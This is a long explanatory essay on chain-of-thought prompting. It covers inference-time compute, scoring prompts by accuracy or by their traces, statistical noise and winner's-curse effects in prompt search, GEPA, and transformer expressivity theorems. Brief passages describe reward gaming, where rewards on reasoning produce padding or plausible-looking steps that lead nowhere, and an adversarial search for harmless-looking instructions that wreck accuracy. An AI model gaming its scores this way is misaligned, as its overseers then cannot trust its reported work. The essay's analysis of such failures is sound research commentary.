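# Chain-of-thought prompts as inference-time compute, and how to judge them beyond the final answer

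## What a chain-of-thought prompt is and what it means to score one

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers a question. The model builds its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each token from the text so far. On multi-step arithmetic and logic problems, writing out the reasoning first often turns a wrong answer into a right one. Generating the extra text also takes more computation when the model answers. Engineers call this inference-time compute to distinguish it from the computation used in training.

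People usually judge chain-of-thought prompts by counting correct final answers. This is easy with an answer key, but it doesn't show why one prompt beats another or whether the written reasoning was sound. Researchers have therefore proposed scoring other things, such as the computation a prompt causes, the written steps, the model's internal activity, or the prompt's wording. One arithmetic problem is enough to introduce most of the terms these proposals share.

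### One problem, two prompts

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the paper that gave the technique its name, includes a problem that asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model's input placed a solved example before this question, about a man who buys cans of tennis balls. When the example showed only its answer, 11, the model also gave only an answer, 27. When the example also showed its working (5 balls, plus 2 cans of 3, makes 11), the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

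The *prompt* is the instruction, worked examples, or both that someone adds to the question. Here it is the tennis-ball example. The *trace* is the reasoning text that the model writes in one attempt, before its *final answer* of 9. A *step* is a segment of the trace that one can score by itself, such as the subtraction. Where a step ends is partly convention. In their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) warn that simple rules, such as cutting at every sentence or blank line, can give steps of inconsistent size because models learn their layout from their training data.

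Wei and colleagues wrote eight worked examples by hand and used them for most of their arithmetic tests. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the examples more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models. They didn't help models with fewer than roughly 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which produced fluent but illogical chains of thought and often did worse than when they answered directly.

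Later in 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues found in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the examples were not essential. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, then used a second prompt to get the final answer. With a version of GPT-3, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%, and on MultiArith, an easier set, from 17.7% to 78.7%. Eight worked examples still did better, at 48.7% and 93.0%, but someone had to write them for each kind of task.

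Those models seldom wrote out steps unless asked, but current ones do. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Reasoning models* describes a separate class of reasoning tokens that the company's models produce in addition to the visible reply. Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, calls reasoning models a standard part of new releases, often with five or six effort settings. A step-by-step prompt for such a model redirects reasoning that would have happened anyway, so its effect is harder to isolate than it was in 2022.

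### Why written steps are extra computation

Every new token takes one more pass through the model's layers. *Why We Think* (2025), an essay on reasoning at answer time, estimates roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or about a trillion operations per token for a model with 540 billion parameters. If the model answers the apple problem directly, it has to compute the number in the passes over the question and the few words before the answer. The worked trace is about fifty tokens long, so the model makes about fifty more passes before it answers. A harder problem can have a longer trace, and so more computation.

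The passes also build on one another, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input to later passes. Once "3" is in the text, the pass that adds 6 can start from it instead of having to do both the subtraction and the addition in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. Theorists describe this as a gain in serial computation, meaning operations that must happen one after another.

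Wei and colleagues tested whether the content of the steps matters or only the number of forward passes. They prompted models to write a row of dots as long as the equation needed to solve the problem. Accuracy was about the same as with direct answers, and this was also true when the model gave its answer before its reasoning. Extra tokens alone therefore did not explain the gain from chain-of-thought prompting in those models, though nobody had trained them to make use of dots.

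Much of what a model computes in a pass does not appear in the text it writes. At each layer and token position, the model holds a vector of numbers called its *hidden state*. In *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Bharadwaj (2024) studied a four-layer toy model that had learned to print dots in place of its working on a number puzzle. Bharadwaj converted the hidden states at each layer into the tokens they made most likely, and found numbers from the puzzle and its working in the first two layers and mostly dots in the last. In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025), a simple linear classifier, or probe, used the hidden states of a full-sized model to separate correct from incorrect traces about 80% of the time. Even when a trace ends in a wrong answer, its hidden states often contain what the model needs to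 solve the problem, according to experiments that *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) builds on.

### The value of a prompt

Take one model and a set of questions D. Given a prompt p and a question x, the model produces a trace r and a final answer a. Models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so the same prompt and question can give different traces on different attempts. Let u(x, r, a) be a number for how good one attempt was, its utility. The value of the prompt is the average utility:

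V(p) = E[ u(x, r, a) ], with x drawn from D, and r and a drawn from the model given p and x.

Outcome scoring sets u to 1 if the final answer is right and to 0 if it is wrong. V(p) is then accuracy, and the trace no longer appears in the formula. Automatic prompt optimisation usually targets this accuracy. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, defines the best prompt template as the one with the highest expected score over a dataset of questions and reference outputs. *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) observes that recent optimisation algorithms use different methods but all maximise the same expected reward.

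A *proxy* is a measurable score that stands in for the quality we care about. Each alternative to outcome scoring uses a different u in the formula, such as a grade for the steps or the reading of a probe. To score hidden states or the prompt's wording, u must also take p as an input, but the rest of the formula stays the same.

Even when outcome scoring only marks an answer 1 or 0, the score depends on how the answer is extracted from the output. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model one worked example from GSM8K. Accuracy was 3.0% when a fixed rule searched the output for an answer in the dataset's own format and 86.9% when a follow-up prompt asked the model to state its answer as a number, with nearly all of the difference due to the extraction method.

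V(p) is also an average that can only be estimated, in practice by sampling m attempts at each of n questions and averaging the results. If the chance of success on a question is q, the mean of m attempts at it has variance q(1 − q)/m. For a contest set of 30 questions, each with an even chance of success, one attempt per question gives a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Eight attempts per question reduce it to about 3, which is still too large to reliably distinguish two prompts that differ by two points.

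In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by sampling 16 system prompts (standing instructions placed ahead of the question) and 128 responses to each question. The true differences between prompts were larger than the sampling noise on a benchmark of precise instruction-following, but smaller on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics contest. Different contest problems also favoured different prompts, so averaging over more problems made the prompts look more alike. A prompt's value therefore depends on the set of questions used to measure it, and a prompt with a middling average may be the best one for part of that set.

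### Scoring a trace, a prompt or a model

A trace score rates one attempt. Lee and Hockenmaier group the criteria in use into four types: groundedness (whether a step agrees with the facts given), validity (whether it is free of errors), coherence (whether earlier steps supply what it relies on), and utility (whether it helps to reach the right answer, which is a narrower sense than u). Process reward models, which are trained to grade each step, mostly target validity or utility.

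A trace can reach a right answer through invalid reasoning, or a wrong answer through valid reasoning. Wei and colleagues read 50 traces with right answers from a model called LaMDA, on easy problems, and found only two that had reached the answer by coincidence. On the olympiad-level set Omni-MATH, Lee and Hockenmaier report that the share of right answers with invalid traces reached 51.8%. Kojima and colleagues show a sensible trace with an answer that doesn't match the key. It says that a toy car belongs in a child's room and that the room is in a house, so the answer is "house". The key had "child's room".

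Scoring a prompt means holding the model fixed and averaging results over many questions and traces. Kojima and colleagues scored 16 wordings this way on MultiArith. "Let's think step by step" scored highest at 78.7%, compared with 17.7% with no added sentence. "Let's think" alone scored 57.5%, "Don't think. Just feel." 18.8%, and a remark about the beautiful day 13.1%.

Scoring a model means holding the prompt fixed and changing the model. Scoring a prompt and scoring a model are easy to confuse because they use the same kind of numbers. The figures below are GSM8K accuracies that Pushkin and colleagues obtained from three models released in 2024. The worked examples come from the dataset, and a follow-up prompt extracted the resulting answers.

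| Model | Question alone | With "Let's think step by step" | With eight worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6% | 90.9% | 86.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3% | 81.4% | 79.8% |

Each row compares prompts and each column compares models. With worked examples instead of the bare question, Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, scored almost 11 points lower, while Llama, a general-purpose model, scored more than 12 points higher. Mathstral leads Llama by 16.5 points on the bare question but trails it by almost 7 with worked examples. Pushkin and colleagues attribute the losses to the burden of imitating somebody else's style and format. Whatever the cause, V(p) depends on both the prompt and the model, so a ranking of prompts for one model may not hold for another.

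The gain from a step-by-step prompt is the difference between its score and the score for a direct answer, so it also depends on how the direct answer was obtained. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) used two methods. They either asked the model for the answer alone, or began the answer for it and cut it off after at most 16 tokens. Many models wrote out their reasoning even when asked for the answer alone. Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship tested with its reasoning mode off, gained 2.7 points on competition mathematics when the direct answer came from the first method and 16.0 when it came from the second. Among 29 open-weight models, changing the method reversed which model gained more in about one in five pairs. A reported gain therefore means little without knowing how the experimenters got the direct answer.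 The flagship models of three leading developers also no longer let users switch reasoning off.

### What a proxy has to do

A proxy for judging prompts has to put prompts in the right order. Being good at ranking traces does not guarantee this. Suppose that prompt A yields right answers 80% of the time and prompt B 60%, and that a scorer gives A's right traces 0.7 and its wrong ones 0.3. Prompt B asks for a formal style, which the scorer likes, so B's right traces get 0.9 and its wrong ones 0.5. Within each prompt the scorer separates right from wrong perfectly. Yet A averages 0.62 and B 0.74, and the worse prompt wins. (The numbers are invented; the error needs only a bonus that one prompt attracts more than another.)

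A proxy should also measure something that accuracy does not, such as whether right answers rest on sound steps. This is in tension with the requirement that it rank prompts correctly, because if the correct ranking is by accuracy, a perfect proxy can only reproduce that ranking. A proxy that measures something more needs to be checked against another standard, such as people's judgements of the steps.

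A proxy that merely reproduces accuracy can still be useful if it takes less compute or works without an answer key. Outcome scoring is slow inside a search. Gao and colleagues needed around 1,400 seconds for each round of scoring 16 prompts, even with only two attempts per question. Ariel and colleagues used a simpler statistic, though to compare models rather than prompts. They counted how often a model's answers ran past 16 tokens when it was supposed to answer directly, as a sign of unrequested reasoning. The count needs no answer key, and on mathematics, 50 questions gave almost the same result as the full run. On HotpotQA, where answers are often long names, length no longer indicated reasoning and the correction they based on it did not help, so a score like this has to be checked again on each new kind of question.

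The hardest requirement is that the score stay meaningful when someone optimises prompts to raise it. A search for high-scoring prompts will find whatever raises the score, whether or not it is wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists the forms this takes when training rewards the reasoning itself: plausible steps that lead nowhere, padding when longer reasoning earns more reward, and mathematical-looking text that skips the needed calculation. *Why We Think* recounts that the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 failed to make step-by-step rewards work, partly because those rewards made training easier to game. Gaming a score is even easier with prompts. If the score rises with length, an instruction to restate the question before answering will raise it without adding any reasoning. Such a score is still useful for comparing prompts that people wrote without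 regard to it, but it is a poor target for optimisation.

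## The case for scoring prompts by final answers

One reason to score prompts by final answers is that checking an answer takes almost no work. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) scores answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with a short program that takes the last boxed expression in the output, tidies its notation and compares it with the answer key. No person or second model has to judge the answer, so two laboratories that run the program on the same outputs get the same score.

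Accuracy also puts very different prompts on one scale. A prompt that produces three lines and one that produces three pages both score 1 for a right answer. Most people who ask a model for a total or a diagnosis care first about whether it is right. Accuracy also doesn't depend on any theory of how the model reasons. It would remain a valid measure even if the written steps turned out to have little to do with the computation behind the answer, whereas a grade for the steps would lose much of its meaning.

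Accuracy may also be a proxy for some of the other qualities people ask for. In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) measured six properties of seven models on four benchmarks. Accuracy correlated strongly with consistency over repeated attempts, robustness to rewording, and efficiency. The correlation with consistency is the most informative, because the other two are partly built in. The researchers measured robustness only on questions the model had first answered correctly, and they defined efficiency as a trade-off with correctness.

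### How automatic prompt search uses final answers

A score that a program can compute is also a score that a program can search with. Most automatic prompt optimisers run some version of this loop:

1. A language model proposes candidate prompts.
2. The target model answers a set of questions with each candidate.
3. A program compares the answers with the key and averages the results.
4. The optimiser keeps the candidates that score best.
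5. The proposing model revises them, and the loop repeats until the budget runs out.

In 2022, Zhou and colleagues introduced APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer), which applied this idea to instructions written by a language model. OPRO, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, also showed the prompt-writing model earlier prompts and their scores so that it could look for a better one. Both methods gave each prompt a single score, which provided little information about why an answer had failed.

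Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, gave the proposing model much more information. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, starts with a pool of one simple prompt. In each round it picks a prompt from the pool and runs it on three training questions. A language model then receives the traces, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message or a list of documents the system failed to find. It uses these to write a revised prompt, which GEPA runs on the same three questions. If the average score rises, the revision joins the pool and GEPA scores it on a larger validation set. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

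GEPA therefore uses traces to write prompts and uses task scores to choose between them. A revision that made the reasoning sounder but didn't raise the score on those three questions would not enter the pool.

To choose which prompt to revise, GEPA finds the prompts that hold the best score on at least one validation question. It removes any that another prompt matches or beats on every question, then draws at random from the rest, favouring those that lead on more questions. On four tasks with the model Qwen3 8B, this rule gave an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when GEPA always revised the prompt with the best overall score.

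The table gives some of the test scores that Agrawal and colleagues report for Qwen3 8B. MIPROv2 is an earlier optimiser that searches over instructions and worked examples together. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights rather than its prompt.

| Method | HotpotQA | AIME 2025 | LiveBench-Math | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 42.3 | 27.3 | 48.7 | 45.2 |
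| MIPROv2 | 55.3 | 20.0 | 46.6 | 47.8 |
| GRPO | 43.3 | 38.0 | 51.3 | 48.9 |
| GEPA | 62.3 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 54.9 |

GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task, and GEPA used about 1,800 to 7,100. With GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA raised the six-task average from 53.0 to 65.2, and the runs cost $86 in total.

The gains are smaller when a system has only one chain-of-thought prompt. The HotpotQA system has several prompts, including some for writing search queries, so GEPA could also improve what the system searched for. The two mathematics tasks use a single chain-of-thought prompt, and Qwen3 8B gained 4.7 and 3.3 points on them. The 12-point gain on AIME 2025 in the paper's abstract is the margin over MIPROv2, whose prompt did worse than the starting prompt. GEPA's prompt produced seven more correct answers than the starting prompt in 150 attempts at 30 problems.

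Giummarra and colleagues later tested GEPA on two newer reasoning models. On 250 problems from MATH-500, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen3.8-27B. Neither model improved on HotpotQA, and for Qwen the search returned the one-line prompt it started with.

Several successors to GEPA appeared in autumn 2026. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) adds a component that keeps a history of each task, picks training tasks likely to be informative, and supplies past successes for comparison with new failures. *AdaGEPA* (2026) adapts how the search allocates its feedback. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) aims to reduce the checking of candidates, which Agrawal and colleagues found used most of GEPA's budget. How much checking a search can skip depends on how noisy the scores are.

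### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose one prompt gets 80% of questions right and another 82%, and each answers its own random sample of n questions. A single 0-or-1 score has variance q(1 − q), which is 0.16 for the first prompt and 0.1476 for the second. With independent samples the variances add, so the standard error of the measured gap is

SE = √((0.16 + 0.1476) / n).

By convention, a gap is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors wide. Setting 0.02 = 1.96 × SE gives n ≈ 2,950, so each prompt needs about 3,000 questions for a measured gap of 2 points to be significant. Even then, the test would miss a true 2-point gap about half the time, because the measured gap varies around 2 points and often falls below the threshold. Detecting the gap four times out of five takes about 6,000 questions per prompt. With 500 questions per prompt, the measured gap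 would have to be almost 5 points to be significant.

Published comparisons often ignore this. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such tests, re-analysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Much of the noise arises because some questions are harder than others, and one sample may happen to contain more of the hard ones. Giving both prompts the same questions removes a good part of it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of the gap in that case as

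(Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)) / n.

The covariance is positive when both prompts tend to succeed on the same questions, which reduces the variance of the gap between their scores. For 0-or-1 scores, the formula simplifies. If b is the share of questions that only the first prompt gets right and c the share that only the second gets right, the gap is b − c and its variance is (b + c − (b − c)²) / n.

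The Qwen result on MATH-500 shows how much pairing helps. Of the 250 problems, Qwen solved 204 with both prompts, 22 only with GEPA's prompt, 3 only with the starting prompt, and 21 with neither. GEPA's prompt therefore led by 19 problems, or 7.6 points. The standard error of that difference is 3.0 points if the two scores are treated as independent samples, and 1.9 if they are paired by problem. Getting the same reduction without pairing would take about two and a half times as many problems.

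Suppose the prompts at 80% and 82% disagree on 10% of questions, with only the better prompt right on 6% and only the other right on 4%. Testing both on the same 960 or so questions is then as informative as testing each on 3,000 separate ones. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, found that rewriting an instruction typically gave a variance of 0.03 to 0.2 per question. At those values, detecting the same 2-point gap takes between about 300 and 1,900 shared questions.

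Pairing does not remove the randomness in the model's own answers, but averaging over several sampled answers to each question reduces it. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated the combined effect on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for typical pairs of models that solve about half of them. Without pairing or averaging, two models' scores must differ by 11 points to be statistically significant. Either method alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and both together lower it to between 2 and 4. Two prompts for the same model are likely to be more alike than two models, so prompt comparisons should benefit at least as much.

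Miller advises against removing the randomness by making the model always choose its most likely token, because this can change the average score and can turn noise that averaging would remove into differences between questions that it cannot.

### Picking the best prompt inflates its score

Prompt search creates another problem. The winner of a search is partly the best prompt and partly the luckiest. Take k prompts that are equally good and score each on n questions. If the errors are independent, the winner's score exceeds its true value by about

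c × σ / √n,

where σ is the standard deviation of a single score and c is the average size of the largest of k draws from a standard normal distribution. For 4 prompts c is 1.03, and for 16 it is 1.77. If 16 prompts each have a true accuracy of 80% and each answers its own 100 questions, σ/√n is 4 points and the winner scores about 87% on average. Using the same questions for all the prompts makes the effect smaller, since a lucky draw of easy questions helps every prompt alike.

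Hu and Tang measured the effect in GEPA by rescoring its winning prompts on 600 questions that the search had never used. With 16 validation questions, the validation score rose 38.8 points on TREC, which involves sorting questions by type, but the real gain was 19.2. On Banking77, which involves identifying the intent behind a bank customer's message, the score rose 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2. On GSM8K, it rose 6.2 points for a prompt that was 0.9 points worse than the original. With 256 validation questions, the validation and real results differed by at most 3 points.

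This bias does not affect GEPA's published gains, because Agrawal and colleagues measured them on separate test questions. The small validation sets didn't seem to harm the search either. In longer runs on TREC, GEPA's real gain was 18.5 points with 16 validation questions and 19.0 with 256. The gains may have been this close because the smaller set let GEPA try about ten times as many prompts. So a search can use few validation questions if someone then tests the winning prompt properly. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) does this, using 24 validation tasks and 500 test tasks on different topics.

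Without a separate test, even a large validation gain can mislead. Giummarra and colleagues also ran SkillOpt, an optimiser that edits a page of advice placed ahead of the question. On HotpotQA with Qwen, its validation score rose by 15.6 points while the score on new questions fell by 3.2. Hu and Tang tried stricter rules for accepting a new prompt, including a significance test and a second round of confirmation, but over whole runs none of them beat simply keeping whichever prompt scored higher. Scoring the first and last prompts on 64 unused questions did remove the average bias, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

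These problems affect any score averaged over a sample of questions, not just final-answer accuracy. Such a score is noisy, and choosing the highest of many inflates it. Using more questions reduces both problems, but not the weaknesses that follow.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model can make two errors that cancel, guess from the form of the question, or recall an answer and write an argument that doesn't support it. Outcome scoring gives full marks each time. Imagine two prompts, each tried on 100 questions:

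| | Right, sound trace | Right, unsound trace | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 78 | 2 | 20 | 80% |
| Prompt B | 60 | 20 | 20 | 80% |

A and B tie under outcome scoring, and testing them on more questions would not separate them. But one in 40 of A's right answers rests on bad reasoning, compared with one in 4 of B's. A student who learns from B's working, or an auditor who relies on it, will often be misled.

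The difference may also show up later as lost accuracy. If the questions are changed so that half the unsound routes stop working while the sound ones still succeed, prompt A falls to 79% and prompt B to 70%. But if the same shortcuts work on the new questions, the two prompts remain tied, and a user who only needs the answers has no reason to prefer A.

How often this happens depends heavily on difficulty. Wei and colleagues found a rate of 2 in 50 on easy problems, while Lee and Hockenmaier report just over half on olympiad problems. Prompt B's one in four is well within that range, so the split between A and B is plausible. But both figures describe models on a set of questions rather than competing prompts, so they don't show that real prompts differ so much.

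An automatic check by Şenol and colleagues gives weaker evidence that accuracy and sound steps don't always go together. They used a language classifier to look for contradictions between each sentence of a trace and the next. Over 28 combinations of model and benchmark, this measure of coherence had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy. But with so few data points, only a correlation above roughly 0.37 would have been significant. The check is also crude, since a trace can contain a false step without contradicting itself. The lack of correlation could mean that coherence is separate from accuracy or that the classifier measured coherence badly.

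### What a single mark leaves out

Outcome scoring provides one bit of information about a trace, regardless of its length. When the answer is wrong, that bit doesn't show which step failed, or whether the reasoning failed at all.

Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's objective so that it searched for harmless-looking instructions that lowered accuracy. One result added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to an ordinary prompt, and GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that most ended with the literal placeholder text from the formatting instruction instead of a number. The score alone would have suggested that the trivia had made the model much worse at mathematics.

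Gains can be just as ambiguous, because a table of accuracies doesn't show whether a prompt changed the format of a model's answers or something more substantive. In the tests by Giummarra and colleagues, GEPA's prompt for DeepSeek included instructions to give only the boxed answer, to prefer exact values to decimals, and to write multiple-choice answers in a particular form. The researchers attribute much of the improvement to near-misses that became exact matches. For Qwen they saw signs of a more substantive change, including a rise from 63.5% to 92.3% on intermediate algebra, though they treat results for single topics as exploratory.

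GEPA supplements the single bit from final-answer scoring by using a language model to diagnose what went wrong in the traces. The diagnosis may be wrong, and the only test of it is whether the next prompt scores higher.

Scoring by final answer also requires an answer key. Contest problems come with one, but many requests for advice, analysis or proof do not. Even with a key, matching gets harder as answers get more complex. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model by rewarding right answers and a required layout. They first matched answers with fixed rules, but had to use a language model to mark them once the problems allowed several valid forms of answer. Marking this way takes more compute, and the resulting score is easier to dispute. An outcome reward model, trained to predict whether a solution is right, can score without a key, but training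 it still requires final-answer labels.

### Criteria proposed beside correctness

Tang and colleagues also proposed three measures of a trace to report alongside accuracy, and applied them to their own model:

- *Comprehensibility* is how easily a reader can follow the trace. A language model compared pairs of traces on 90 AIME problems and usually preferred theirs to those of four other models.
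- *Reproducibility* is how well a weaker model learns from the traces. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 78.4 after training on 100,000 of their traces, compared with 72.6 after training on 800,000 from DeepSeek-R1.
- *Efficiency* is the average length of correct traces. On AIME problems that all five models solved, theirs averaged 6,368 tokens, less than half the length of the others.

These results compare models, and the measures would not transfer equally well to prompts. Efficiency would be easy to use, since one could hold the model fixed and count tokens on the questions that both prompts get right. Comprehensibility would need many calls to a judge, and the judge here was a language model, so its judgments may not match those of human readers. Reproducibility would need a separate training run for each prompt, which would take far too much compute inside a prompt search.

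None of the three directly tests whether the steps are valid, although the judge looked for reasoning flaws. A short, readable trace can still contain a false step. Efficiency also depends on outcome scoring, because it counts only correct traces. If it counted incorrect ones too, a prompt that made the model answer immediately would score best.

Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, questioned whether the last answer in a trace is the right one to mark. They had a model write one full trace for each problem, always choosing the most likely next token, and cut the trace wherever a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" suggested a change of direction. They then had the model continue from each cut to an answer, and compared the most common of these answers with the one at the end of the original trace.

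One experiment restarted seven open-weight models from many points in their reasoning traces on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests. In most cases, the most common answer across these restarts was right at least as often as the original final answer, with gains of up to 13.3 percentage points on the 2024 problems and 10 on the 2025 problems. Where accuracy improved, the model could apparently reach the right answer from many points in the trace before the original run went wrong.

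The size of the benefit is uncertain. Each contest has 30 problems, so each problem counts for 3.3 percentage points, and the largest gain is four problems. Accuracy fell in two comparisons, by 6.7 and 3.3 points. These drops are hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that the most common answer was never wrong when the last answer was right.

The comparison also favours the new method, which uses many continuations for each problem while the baseline gets a single answer. A fairer baseline would be a majority vote over fresh traces with the same total computation. The researchers also limited every call to 8,192 new tokens, so a continuation that starts late in a trace could run past the point where the original had to stop.

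The study suggests that a prompt can score low even if it usually leads the model to the right answer, because the model then loses that answer near the end. Scoring the most common answer from the different cuts would reveal this, but it requires an answer key. In the same experiments, these answers varied less on problems that the model got right, so their agreement could be a rough sign of reliability when there is no key. But agreement would also favor a prompt that led the model to the same wrong answer every time.

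## The case for scoring the computation a prompt elicits

A prompt that makes a model write out its working also makes it compute for longer, and this may be the main reason such prompts help. On this view, a prompt should be scored on how many operations it gets the model to perform in sequence and whether those are the operations the problem needs. Support for this view comes from theorems about transformers, the type of neural network behind almost all large language models, and from experiments that vary the amount and content of the text separately.

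### Why one pass is not enough

A transformer is a stack of layers, and the number of layers doesn't depend on the input's length. In each layer, every token position reads from earlier positions through attention, then updates its own hidden state. The layer does this for all positions at once, so a longer input adds parallel work but no sequential work. Information can move from earlier positions to later ones, but only upward through the stack, so a result that appears in the last layer cannot go back to the first.

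Writing a token gets around this limit because the token enters the first layer at the next position. In a 60-layer model, a result from layer 60 can then pass through another 60 layers.

Parity is a simple example. The task is to decide whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of 1s. For the string 101101, a model can start from 0 and flip its answer at each 1:

| Bit read | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
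|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running parity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last entry is 0, so the number of 1s is even. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and the next bit. A model that writes the entries down therefore needs to do only one small computation per forward pass, however long the string is.

### The main theorems

Theorists who study how a transformer's power changes with the input length n usually assume log precision. This means the number of bits in each stored number grows like log n, just enough to number the positions. Without intermediate tokens, such a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a polynomial number of gates, where a gate can take a majority vote over any number of inputs.

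Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what intermediate tokens add. Let CoT(t(n)) be the set of problems that a transformer can solve after writing t(n) intermediate tokens, and TIME(t(n)) the set that a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps. Ignoring logarithmic factors in the upper bound, they proved that

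TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²).

The left side means that each written token can do the work of one machine step. The consequences depend on how fast the trace grows:

- If the trace grows like log n, the transformer gains little. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem on which a trace this short would help.
- If it grows in proportion to n, the transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input once with a fixed amount of memory. The running parity above is an automaton with two states.
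- If it grows like a polynomial in n, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

The left side needs more assumptions than the right. Its construction uses idealised attention that divides its weight evenly among the best-matching positions, and each position can attend only to earlier ones. The construction also slightly generalises the usual way of rescaling a layer's input.

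Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a similar result for models whose numbers have a constant number of bits, which is closer to real hardware. With T written steps, such a transformer can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. In the proof, the model writes the output of one gate at each step, and later steps can read it. The position encoding specifies which gate comes next and where its two inputs are. Attention fetches the two values, and the rest of the layer combines them. For inputs of length n, each hidden state needs only about log n numbers, but the proof allows different parameters for each n.

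Whether parity requires written steps depends on the transformer's numerical precision. At constant precision and without a chain of thought, a transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class without majority gates. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that parity lies outside AC⁰, so direct answers must sometimes be wrong for long enough strings. At log precision, a transformer can count the 1s in parallel, and Li and colleagues found that one layer was enough to learn parity.

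A better example of a serial problem is computing the result of a long sequence of shuffles of five objects. The order of the shuffles matters, and theorists believe no TC⁰ circuit can solve the problem. Li and colleagues trained two groups of small transformers on it. One group learned to write the result after each shuffle and read it back. The other group was trained to predict the same partial results but could not feed them back in. The second group mostly scored about 20%, the rate for guessing one of five, while the first group solved the task well. Since both groups were trained on the same information, the difference came from feeding results back.

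These theorems give good reason to think that written steps can add serial computation, but they are a weak basis for scoring a prompt. Part of the theory is conjecture, because nobody has ruled out that TC⁰ contains every polynomial-time problem (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*). The results also concern what some setting of the parameters could do on inputs of unlimited length. A real model has only the setting it got from training, and a 20-bit string may be short enough for its layers to handle directly. Kolaitis and Sengupta call the link between these results and the behaviour of trained models a central challenge for the field.

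### Tokens without content

If chain-of-thought prompts help because they add computation, meaningless tokens might help too. Wei and colleagues saw no benefit from a row of dots in 2022. One theoretical explanation is that dots give the model more positions to work at, but the next dot is the same whatever the model has computed, so the model can't feed its results back into the first layer. The dots make the circuit wider but not deeper, so even a polynomial number of them leaves a transformer within TC⁰.

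Width can still be valuable. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters on a puzzle called 3SUM. The input is a list of short digit strings, and the model must determine whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both end in 0. A list of 12 items has 220 triples but only 66 pairs. With enough dots, the model can give each pair its own position and process all the pairs in parallel, adding the two items and checking for a third that completes the sum.

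With 12 items, the model scored 100% when it had filler dots. The model without dots had to answer at once and scored 66%, close to guessing, even though it trained for five times as many passes through the data. On an easier task with pairs and disguised inputs, accuracy was 78.7% without intermediate tokens, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with a written chain of thought.

The model needed special training to benefit from the dots. Half of its examples contained dots, and half contained a written solution that listed the sums of pairs, which the model could also compute in parallel. Training on dots alone left accuracy at about 71% on lists of 14, no better than answering immediately. Pfau and colleagues also tried written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as they do in most human reasoning, and the model did not learn to use the dots in eight of nine runs.

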